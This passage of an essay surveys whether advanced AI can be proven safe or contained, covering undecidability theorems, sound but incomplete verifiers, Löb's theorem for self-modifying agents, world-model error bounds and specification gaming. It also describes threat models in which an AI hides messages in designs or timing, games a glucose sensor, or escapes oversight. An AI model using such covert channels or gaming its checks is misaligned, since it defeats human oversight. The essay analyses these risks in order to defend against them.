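*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a superintelligence locked in an isolated computer. It considers a control program that predicts whether the superintelligence would harm people if run on a certain input, and runs the superintelligence only if it would not. Such a program cannot exist because it would have to recognise harm in every case, so the paper concludes that containment is "incomputable".

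They extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any program, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language contains an instruction that harms humans. They also answer the objection that engineers already verify some software. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. In their view, the best possible method would have an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive".

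A more recent paper of this kind, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), uses Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any AI expressive enough to be an AGI will behave in ways nobody can fully predict.

Yampolskiy (2020) makes a wider case in *On Controllability of AI*, arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI and that the best they can hope for is "Safer AI". He points out that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before putting resources into it, and that nobody has done so for controlling AI. He concentrates on the hardest version, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks people will eventually have to face it and may get only one chance. He accepts that people can verify simple systems, such as a fixed program that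 plays noughts and crosses, but holds that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where extinction is possible.

This last claim is hard to accept, because reducing the chance of a catastrophe from one in ten to one in a million would be an enormous gain, even though some risk would remain. Requiring complete certainty would also rule out every other technology, and the advocates of proof have mostly said they are not promising it. Concentrating on the hardest case has a drawback too. As Yampolskiy notes, a solution to it would cover the easier cases, such as an AGI that cannot rewrite itself, but a failure would leave open whether those can be solved.

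The complaint that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable is fair, but it doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between using "impossible" to mean a mathematical proof from stated axioms and using it to mean "I can't see any way to do that." The paper aims for the first. However, it defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence, which is too vague for a theorem to settle. Its claim that the control problem as a whole is impossible therefore looks closer to the second.

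### Proving one chosen program safe

The theorems rule out a single method that can decide whether any given program is safe. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that they do not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Similarly, no algorithm can decide which mathematical statements have proofs, yet mathematicians regularly prove theorems. Engineers have also proved important properties of particular programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system.

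Even cases that once looked hopeless can be solved. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with abstract computers that have only five internal states. About 40 of these seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, and larger machines remain out of reach.

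The ability to run any program does not rule out a proof either. Consider a third version of the pump:

```
run M on the request and call the answer x
if x > 10:
    deliver 10
else:
    deliver x
```

M can be any program, even a superintelligence. Nobody can say in general what x will be, or whether M will ever produce it. But the original two-case proof still works, so the pump never delivers more than 10 units, provided that M has no other way to control it. The pump is unpredictable in the way that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe, yet it meets its specification. The machine that Alfonseca and colleagues assume is different because the programs it runs can reach the harmful instruction directly. That makes it unsafe on some inputs, so it cannot be proved safe.

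Harm defined as "more than 10" is unusually easy to recognise. For an AGI that writes letters and designs molecules, the check would have to recognise harm in a letter or a molecule. That is a serious difficulty, but it comes from the specification and the world model and has little to do with the halting problem.

A finite proof can cover a program that runs forever. Kang and Kim explain that the usual method is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start, that no step of the program destroys, and that excludes any violation. Suppose the pump must never deliver more than 300 units from one cartridge, however many requests it receives. Its program keeps a running total and refuses any request that would take the total above 300. The invariant is that the total is at most 300. This is true at the start, when the total is 0. Each step either leaves the total unchanged or raises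 it to a number the program has checked is at most 300, so the invariant holds after any number of steps, and we can prove this without tracing individual runs.

A proof like this is only as reliable as its axioms. Kang and Kim show that for claims that something will *never* happen, the axioms only need to be consistent, meaning that they never prove both a statement and its negation. If the pump ever did exceed 300 units, a finite record of the run would show it, and the axioms could prove that this run takes place. They would then prove both that the pump never exceeds 300 units and that it does. Gödel showed that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so people have to assume it. For most purposes this is a minor concern, because all proofs in the system rely on the same assumption and logicians have studied it for a century.

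More intelligence would make proofs easier to find, but the theorems would still apply. Kang and Kim consider an AI that suggests possible attacks on a program while a reliable checker tries each one. However good its suggestions are, an AI that follows any computable rule for when to give up will give up too soon on infinitely many unsafe programs. A superintelligence's failure to find a flaw would therefore be evidence of safety, but not proof.

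### The price of a cautious verifier

A verifier is sound but incomplete if it never approves an unsafe system but may fail to approve some safe ones. The theorems allow such verifiers, and some are already in use. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a technology that lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe. Proof-carrying code works the same way, since a program without a proof does not run.

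Pérez-Acle also shows that every sound verifier fails to approve some safe program of about the verifier's length. The program searches for a certificate that would make the verifier approve it, and does something forbidden if it finds one. A sound verifier can never approve this program, because approval would make it unsafe. The search therefore goes on forever, and the program is safe because it never does anything forbidden. If someone extends the verifier to cover this program, the same construction produces another safe program that the new verifier misses.

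People who trust the verifier can see that the program is safe, but the verifier cannot establish it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses a similar construction to argue that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and as good as a person at this kind of reasoning all at once. The problem remains even if the system can express its confidence as probabilities. The paper describes a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but about which a well-calibrated system would always decline to answer.

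Programs written to defeat a verifier may be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. Tiny random programs are weak evidence about AGI, though, and a hostile AI could look for the exceptions.

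This also limits what the small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues allow can mean. An error rate can be small on average over some collection of programs, but Pérez-Acle shows that even a method that uses random numbers cannot have a two-thirds chance of being right about *every* program. If it did, it could be turned into a method that is always right, which is impossible.

Another experiment suggests that a cautious rule may reject a larger share of safe systems as systems grow. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of one simple kind and applied a crude rule that accepts only models that contain no forbidden operation. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A better rule would accept more, and a developer whose program is rejected can rewrite it in a form that is easier to prove safe, much as Dijkstra recommended.

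The number of safe programs a verifier rejects therefore matters less than whether it can approve at least one AGI in practice, which none of the theorems determines.

### Systems built to halt

The most direct published reply is *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). It accepts that nobody can test an arbitrary AI for alignment and concludes that developers should build alignment into the architecture. They would start with a finite set of components proved to have the desired property and operations proved to preserve it. Any finite combination of these would also have the property, so there would be infinitely many systems that are safe by construction. Melo and colleagues present this as support for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

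They add that the system should always halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input. If the input is *L* bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so one could in principle check every output. Checking each output as it appears takes less computation. A "judge" program passes the acceptable outputs and replaces the others with a harmless default, which works for any model that halts. The third pump uses the same method, with the limit of 10 units in place of the judge.

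The guarantee can disappear when developers put the network in a loop, as they do when they turn a language model into an agent that keeps working until it decides it has finished. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving it the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward.

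The counter guarantees that the agent halts, whereas the utility function only gives it a reason to halt, and only if it maximises U. Ensuring that a trained system maximises U is the inner alignment problem, which the proposal was supposed to solve.

Halting also does not guarantee safety, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that always stops within a minute can do a great deal of damage before then. Halting gives the judge a finished output to examine, but the judge still needs a computable definition of an acceptable output, which they take as given.

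### Whether finite hardware offers an escape

Strictly speaking, the halting problem concerns computers with unlimited memory, and every real computer has a fixed amount. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it will repeat itself forever. Watching it for 2ᵐ steps therefore shows whether it ever does something forbidden, so the question is decidable.

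However, 300 bits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An AGI would probably use trillions of bits. Pérez-Acle proves that there is no general shortcut. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about that program if it finishes in time. A checker that is right about every program with *m* bits of memory must therefore take on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some of them, and it must have at least roughly as much memory as they do.

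This limit, too, applies to judging *every* program. Finite memory makes the general question decidable in principle but hardly ever in practice. A well-chosen design can still make a particular question easy. The proof about the pump's cartridge takes a few lines whether the pump has a kilobyte of memory or a terabyte, because it uses the structure of the program instead of listing its states.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that AGI alignment remains unverifiable even on finite hardware. The argument rests on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which states that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic (a standard formal language) that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with specified relations between them. One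 could describe a computer's run as such a structure, with memory cells and moments in time as the objects.

The proof uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M ending in a halt. If M halts, its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true; otherwise the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation holds in all of them. An algorithm that could tell which sentences hold in all finite structures could therefore tell whether M halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as possible hardware and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety on all possible hardware.

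Trakhtenbrot's theorem has little bearing on a machine of fixed size. Gumbau Mezquita states that safety is decidable for any one finite structure, and an AGI would always run on some particular hardware. An AGI that improves itself might move to different hardware, which a certificate for only the old hardware would not cover. Even then, the theorem excludes only a method that works for all sentences. Some proofs, like the one about the cartridge, hold for hardware of every size. Where no such proof is available, the system could wait for a new one before moving.

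Gumbau Mezquita's second argument about fixed hardware is that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for all such problems. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable (fast enough to use) at once. This seems right, but a developer can give up completeness, as the makers of the eBPF verifier did. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that not every specification is hard to check, so developers can look for easier ones.

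### Certifying a system that changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves, where a rule turns each version of a program into the next. The paper finds that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version will still be safe. It concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

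The theorem does not support this conclusion because it assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A developer could choose a rule that never does this, such as accepting a new version only with a proof that it meets the specification. In the third pump, M could rewrite itself every night and compute something new every day, and the dose would still never exceed 10 units.

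Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem does not apply if developers restrict Φ suitably, but says that this reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. The important question is how large the reduction is, and the paper gives no estimate. It treats a system as general only if it can modify itself without restriction. People cannot rewrite their own brains at will, so an AGI that matched them at all cognitive tasks would not obviously need this ability.

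The paper also argues that having one AGI supervise another would not solve the problem, because a supervisor capable of understanding an AGI would itself have to be an AGI and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This may be true of a supervisor that has to judge behaviour unaided. But if the supervised AGI has to supply a proof, a simple proof checker can verify it, and no further supervisor is needed.

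Another of its theorems states that a system can always deceive a verifier that checks only a limited set of outputs, by behaving well on just those outputs. This is a familiar weakness of testing, and it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Requiring a proof for every new version raises a subtler problem, which MIRI's researchers studied in detail. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked how an AI could approve a successor whose goals and reasoning resemble its own. They called such AIs tiling agents because each one produces another like itself, as a tile repeats in a pattern.

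Suppose a parent AI acts only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe, and it tries to build a faster child that follows the same rule. The parent can't work out in advance everything the child will do, so it has to reason generally that whatever the child does will be safe, because the child will act only if T proves the action safe. To reach that conclusion, the parent has to prove, using only T, that any action T proves safe really is safe.

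Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that no consistent system T can prove that everything T proves is true. The theorem states that if T proves "if T proves *p*, then *p* is true", then T already proves *p*. For example, if T could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it would also prove the conjecture itself, whether or not the conjecture is true. If T could prove the same thing about every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent.

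The proof assumes that T proves "if T proves *p*, then *p*". It then uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then *p*".

1. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, because anyone can check a proof mechanically. From S and this fact, T proves *p*.
2. T is strong enough to carry out the reasoning in step 1, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves *p*".
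3. Together with the assumption, this means that T proves "if T proves S, then *p*".
4. That statement is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. By step 1, T proves *p*.

The parent could avoid the difficulty by giving the child weaker axioms, which T can prove reliable. But the grandchild would then need still weaker axioms, and so on. This is a drawback for a machine that is supposed to improve itself, perhaps through the million changes Yudkowsky had in mind.

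Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, especially for agents that must act on probabilities. Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the only kind a real machine can search for.

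Later researchers made progress by changing what the parent has to establish. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adds to the formal system a notion of which statements a reasoner is entitled to assert, distinct from truth. This works fairly well if the second agent only thinks and the parent decides whether to act on its conclusions, but the problem becomes "much harder" if the second agent can act for itself. For a machine that rewrites its own code, Weaver suggests that one could restrict which parts it may change.

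*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three assumptions about an ideal reasoner: it believes whatever follows from its beliefs, it believes that it has those beliefs, and it believes everything its logic can prove. Many models in game theory and computer science use these assumptions, which lead to contradictions if the reasoner can also form sentences that refer to themselves. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid the obstacle, though neither is a design for a self-improving AI.

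Designs with a separate verifier also have a simpler way around the problem. The parent can prove that the child, too, can act only when a fixed proof checker has accepted a proof of safety from T, instead of proving that everything the child does will be safe. This is a fact about the child's code, so T can prove it without proving its own consistency. To conclude that the child's actions are safe, people must also accept that T is consistent, as they must when relying on any proof from T. Löb's theorem is therefore a much greater obstacle to MIRI's original idea of an AI that judges changes to its whole mind than to guaranteed safe AI, where the verifier is outside the AI.

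The drawback of this solution is that the AI is never allowed to replace the checker or its axioms on its own authority. That may not limit the AI much, since one standard set of axioms is enough for nearly all mathematics people have done so far.

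## What can a proof leave out about the real world?

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with software that engineers had checked using a formal verification tool called PropCheck. The check showed that the software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but it did not cover the parachute, the weather or a defective transistor. Andrew Dickson uses this example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique from August 2024. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

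Dickson argues that nobody has proved how any engineered system will behave in the physical world. Drones, for example, do not come with proofs that they cannot crash. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so somebody would probably have produced one by now if it were practical.

Proofs about physical systems do exist, but they depend on assumptions. A commenter on Dickson's essay mentions ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers formally verified part of the system in 2015, and the US aviation authority has since put it into service. The proof assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical trouble. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone could defend the assumptions behind a similar proof for an AGI.

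### Errors in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues' guarantee allows for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe relative to it stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The table shows the bound for an AI that acts once a second:

| Chance of error per step | After a million steps (12 days) | After a billion steps (32 years) |
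|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 37% | Practically 0 |
| One in a billion | 99.9% | 37% |
| One in a trillion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

When ε is small, the bound is very close to e^(−εn), so a system that runs a thousand times longer needs a model a thousand times more reliable to keep the same bound.

The bound is only 37% because the proof no longer applies once the model is wrong about anything, even the colour of a passing car. Most such errors would hurt nobody, so the bound does not mean that there is a 63% chance of disaster.

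Estimating ε is harder. As with the self-driving car, showing with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than one in a billion steps takes about three billion steps without an error. At one step a second, that is 95 years. A thousand machines could do it in five weeks, but the result would apply only to the conditions that came up during the test.

This supports a complaint from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people listed specific threats and checked whether each one is real. But moving the problem has some value. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and points out that developers can reuse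 a world model for many AI systems. Evidence for it could therefore build up over the years, whereas developers have to test each new AI again.

Dickson also accused the advocates of promising a failure rate of 0%. The accusation had some basis, since Tegmark had said in a 2023 talk that he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that guaranteed safe AI needs only a quantified bound on the probability of failure. Dickson answered that a bound of 1% would be of little interest for a DNA synthesis machine. If each attempt to make a pathogen had a 1% chance of success, someone who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound has to be extremely small wherever people or AIs will keep trying to break the system. Dickson also suspects that even a weak bound would require nearly as much modelling as a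 strong one.

### How much detail a model needs

Dickson doubts that anyone could build a good enough model of biology. In his view, the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all more complicated. Simulating the body would also require accurate starting data. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives.

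Ammann replies that a safety proof doesn't need precise predictions. It may be enough for a model to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it covers everything that could happen and perhaps much that couldn't.

For the virus, Ammann suggests asking only whether it can get into a human cell. A computer would pair each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in through a tiny patch of membrane. If a virus had 10 proteins and our cells displayed 3,000, there would be 30,000 pairs to check. If none of them let the virus in, it could not infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

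The test is far easier than simulating a body, although Ammann accepts that it is beyond current capabilities. But an overapproximation can still leave something out. A DNA sequence that encodes a poison, or a virus that kills wheat, might pass the test because neither the poison nor the virus has to enter a human cell through its surface proteins. The model can describe each route to harm crudely, but it has to include all of them.

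Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This proof needs very little biology, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe.

A proof can sometimes avoid simulating complicated physics. Omohundro gives the example of an ideal weight on a spring, whose energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes. Here *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from rest. The first term cannot be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. The energy plays the same role as the invariant that limited the insulin cartridge to 300 units. A commenter thought it very unlikely that systems built from neural networks would have such neat simplifications. Omohundro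 agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but said that people could constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

Anyone writing a proof about a physical system also has to choose how much detail to model. In 2024 a container ship lost power in Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six people. Omohundro cited the accident as one that better guarantees could help prevent. Another commenter asked how anyone would prove that a ship will not lose power. Such a proof is hopelessly difficult at the level of basic physics but trivial for a circuit diagram, which assumes that power sources never fail. Omohundro replied that the aim is to bound the probability of physical failures and limit the damage they cause. That is sensible, but the numbers used to calculate the bound would have to come from experience with real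 generators.

### People, surprises and backup plans

Dalrymple and colleagues would allow for unpredictable people by including in the model a set of things that each person might do. This set is hard to choose. Suppose that a car at 50 km/h needs 14 metres to stop. If the model allows pedestrians to step off the kerb at any moment, nobody can prove the car safe at that speed beside a busy pavement, which rules out ordinary driving. If the model assumes that no one ever steps out less than 14 metres in front of a car, the proof is easy, but ε is much larger because people sometimes do.

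In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and useful. The criticism seems too strong for engineering in general, where people have long worked with conservative limits, but it is a fair challenge when applied to human psychology. Ammann concedes that the approach is less suitable for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and does not recommend it for chatbots.

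An AI could also influence people through the solutions it proposes, for instance by hiding a message in an engineering design. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution meets the specification and another that no other solution does. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. Most practical problems have many acceptable answers, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry. If 1,024 designs qualify, for example, the choice among them carries up to 10 bits. A commenter noted that the AI could still send information by varying how long it takes to answer.

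Monitoring is the main protection against surprises that the model does not cover. Ammann describes a way to make it more useful by pairing an advanced controller, which nobody needs to understand, with a simple, trusted backup. Before each action by the advanced controller, the verifier checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety after that action. If it could not, the backup takes over at once. For example, a car could move forward another metre only if it could still stop in time. The verifier has to predict only a step or two ahead, so errors in the model have less time to accumulate.

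Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, so it makes sense to keep checking the model. A more serious weakness is that a backup controller helps only if it can still reach a safe state. It can stop a car, but it can't recall instructions for making a virus once an AI has published them.

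Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the objection to world models applies to every safety method, since all of them rely on beliefs about the world that could be false. A written model at least makes these beliefs explicit, so people can argue about them. This is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a good enough model.

They add that an AI would need to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. But the AI's model may be in a form that people cannot read or check. An attacker also needs much less knowledge than a defender, since a burglar only has to know about one open window, while proving that a house is secure requires knowing about all of them.

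### What the specification fails to mention

Even a perfect world model would not help if the specification was wrong. Suppose an AI runs the insulin pump, and the specification requires the patient's glucose sensor to show a healthy level. If the AI can only adjust the dose, it has to keep the patient's glucose healthy to meet this requirement, but if it can also recalibrate the sensor, it can meet the requirement more easily by changing the reading.

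This is an example of Goodhart's law. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. People now usually state the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure."

Errors in a specification become more dangerous as the AI gets better at searching. Suppose one in every million plans that meet the specification is harmful. Someone who picks a plan at random from these has a one-in-a-million chance of picking a harmful one. An AI that examines ten million of them will find at least one harmful plan with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, where *n* is ten million, or about 99.995%. It might still choose a different plan, but harmful plans may well be faster or cheaper because they can skip precautions mistakenly left out of the specification. An AI that looks for the best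 plan would then tend to choose a harmful one, with a valid proof that the plan meets the specification.

The same thing can happen with errors in the world model. If the model wrongly treats a dangerous shortcut as safe, an AI that searches for efficient plans is much more likely to take it than someone who never looks for it. An ε measured during ordinary use could therefore be far too low.

In the comments under Dickson's essay, Omohundro argued that engineers' design rules produce bridges that last for centuries, and that an AI could prove that its designs follow them. A commenter replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that followed every rule and still fell down. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover everything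 a specified class of adversary could do, but people would then also have to specify the adversary correctly.

It is hard even to say what the specification for an AI with wide abilities should mention. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

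Ordinary software has this problem too. Another commenter on Dickson's essay imagines a program that sends a series of normal requests to an online database and happens to trigger an unknown bug. A specification that ruled this out would have to describe the faults of every computer the program might contact.

Mistakes also occur in much simpler settings. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI-written programs for robots and other physical systems. In one analysis of failed attempts at robot tasks in test environments, about a quarter involved a success condition that the instructions omitted or contradicted, even though people had every opportunity to state what they wanted.

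### What narrow specifications can do

Supporters reply that a specification can be useful without capturing everything people care about. Ammann would usually specify which situations a system must avoid and, separately, what it should achieve. For an electrical grid, the specification might require that no line ever carry more than its rated current and that every district have power. Neither requirement depends on a theory of human values. Other AI tools could look for strange situations that a draft specification permits, so that people could correct it before relying on it.

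Ammann points out that the gap between what people write and what they mean is also a problem for most other approaches to AI safety. For instance, some developers train a model on principles written in ordinary language, and it is not entirely clear how those principles affect the model's behavior. People can at least inspect a formal specification.

These are good reasons to use narrow specifications, but they do not show that an AGI can be proven safe. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann partly answers this by suggesting that the same methods could produce many narrow systems, which together would cover a lot of useful work. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work these systems would cover, and nobody has a good estimate.

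Omohundro's goal is also narrower than the phrase "provably safe AGI" suggests. He told a commenter that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, so that software has no security holes and hardware does not leak secrets. The commenter objected that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure out of sight. Omohundro called this "potentially huge" and said that his long-term designs require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. Even without that, protecting power stations and laboratories would be valuable because it would remove many of the easiest ways to do harm, but it would not make the AGI itself safe.

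### Failures below the level of the proof

A proof about software usually assumes that the computer works as its designers intended. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a counterexample. A proof based on the circuit diagram might show that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. But in a "rowhammer" attack, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance changes the one in the middle. The proof is still correct about the circuit diagram, because the program never writes to the protected cell.

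A single change of this kind could make the insulin pump exceed its proved limit. Suppose the pump has delivered 290 units, which it stores in binary as 100100010. The first digit stands for 256, so if an attacker flips it to 0, the stored total becomes 34, and the program will deliver another 266 units before it reaches the limit. The patient could receive 556 units from a pump with a valid proof that it never delivers more than 300.

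Omohundro uses the same attack to argue for more proof. He notes that attackers are outpacing manufacturers' fixes. He would build a formal model of the electrical effect, work out which patterns of memory access cause it, and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably avoid those patterns. This could work for rowhammer because researchers already know about it. It would be much harder for an undiscovered effect, and a superintelligence might be the first to find one.

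A proof may also fail to describe the machine that people are actually using. Dickson points out that the buyer of a DNA synthesis machine cannot easily confirm that its circuits match the proof and have no hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, along with hardware that people can trust hasn't been tampered with. Tegmark and Omohundro also rely on cryptography, for instance to let a chip recognise the tokens it needs to keep running.

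### Cryptography without a proof

Like Rabin's encryption scheme, much of this cryptography depends on unproved assumptions, typically that some calculation is easy to do but hard to reverse. Omohundro explains that cryptographers add these assumptions to their axioms. If an assumption is false, a system can be insecure even though every step in its security proof is correct.

AI has begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

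On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A proof that relied on the strength of the affected cryptography would therefore have contained a false assumption from the start.

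The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, which use different mathematics. But people trust these standards for much the same reason they trusted the old ones. The companies write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This is a form of testing, so Dijkstra's warning applies. Even many failed attacks do not show that no attack exists. A superintelligence would also be a stronger attacker than any that had tested the system before.

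More capable attackers could eventually make cryptography more trustworthy. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that this is an ideal time for AI to get good at finding weaknesses, because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway. In the best case, people will gain real confidence in the ones that survive. Omohundro prefers information-theoretic cryptography, which needs no unproved assumption about what is hard to compute. The classic example, the one-time pad, combines a message with a random key of the same length. It is unbreakable if the key stays secret and nobody uses it twice, but both sides have to share an enormous amount of key in advance.

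Other assumptions may also fail, so hardware meant to restrain an AGI would need a way to replace its cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own cryptography several years from now, but now plan to do it in the first half of 2027. However, anyone who gained control of the hardware's update mechanism could remove the restraints.

### Fearing superintelligence without asking for a proof

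Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Yet they do not want humanity to wait for a proof that a superintelligence will be good. They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the world works. Even if it were possible, they think it would probably not be worth it, and they approve of society taking justified risks. This position is striking for Yudkowsky, who in 2005 recommended mathematical proof as the way to keep a self-improving AI stable.

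They think the danger is far too large for the details of a safety proof to matter at this stage. They compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff, where stopping is more urgent than discussing the seat belts. One can therefore accept the most alarming part of what Goertzel called the Scary Idea without requiring a proof before going ahead.

They object to certainty about the real world, which Dalrymple and colleagues do not promise. This objection leaves open whether people could establish a small enough bound on the risk using assumptions they had good reason to believe.

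## What can be formally proved about software and AI systems today?

Engineers can prove a good deal about ordinary software, and in 2026 AI made such proofs far easier to produce. Engineers can prove much less about neural networks, and very little about what an AI agent will do over a whole task. Tegmark and Omohundro's design relies mainly on proofs about ordinary software, because it would translate what a neural network has learned into code.

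### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The standard example of a verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices, so a bug in it can compromise every program that runs on it. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished proving that seL4's C code behaves as a mathematical description of the kernel requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, about 435 lines per person-year, verifying the Linux kernel's more than 40 million lines would take over 90,000 person-years.

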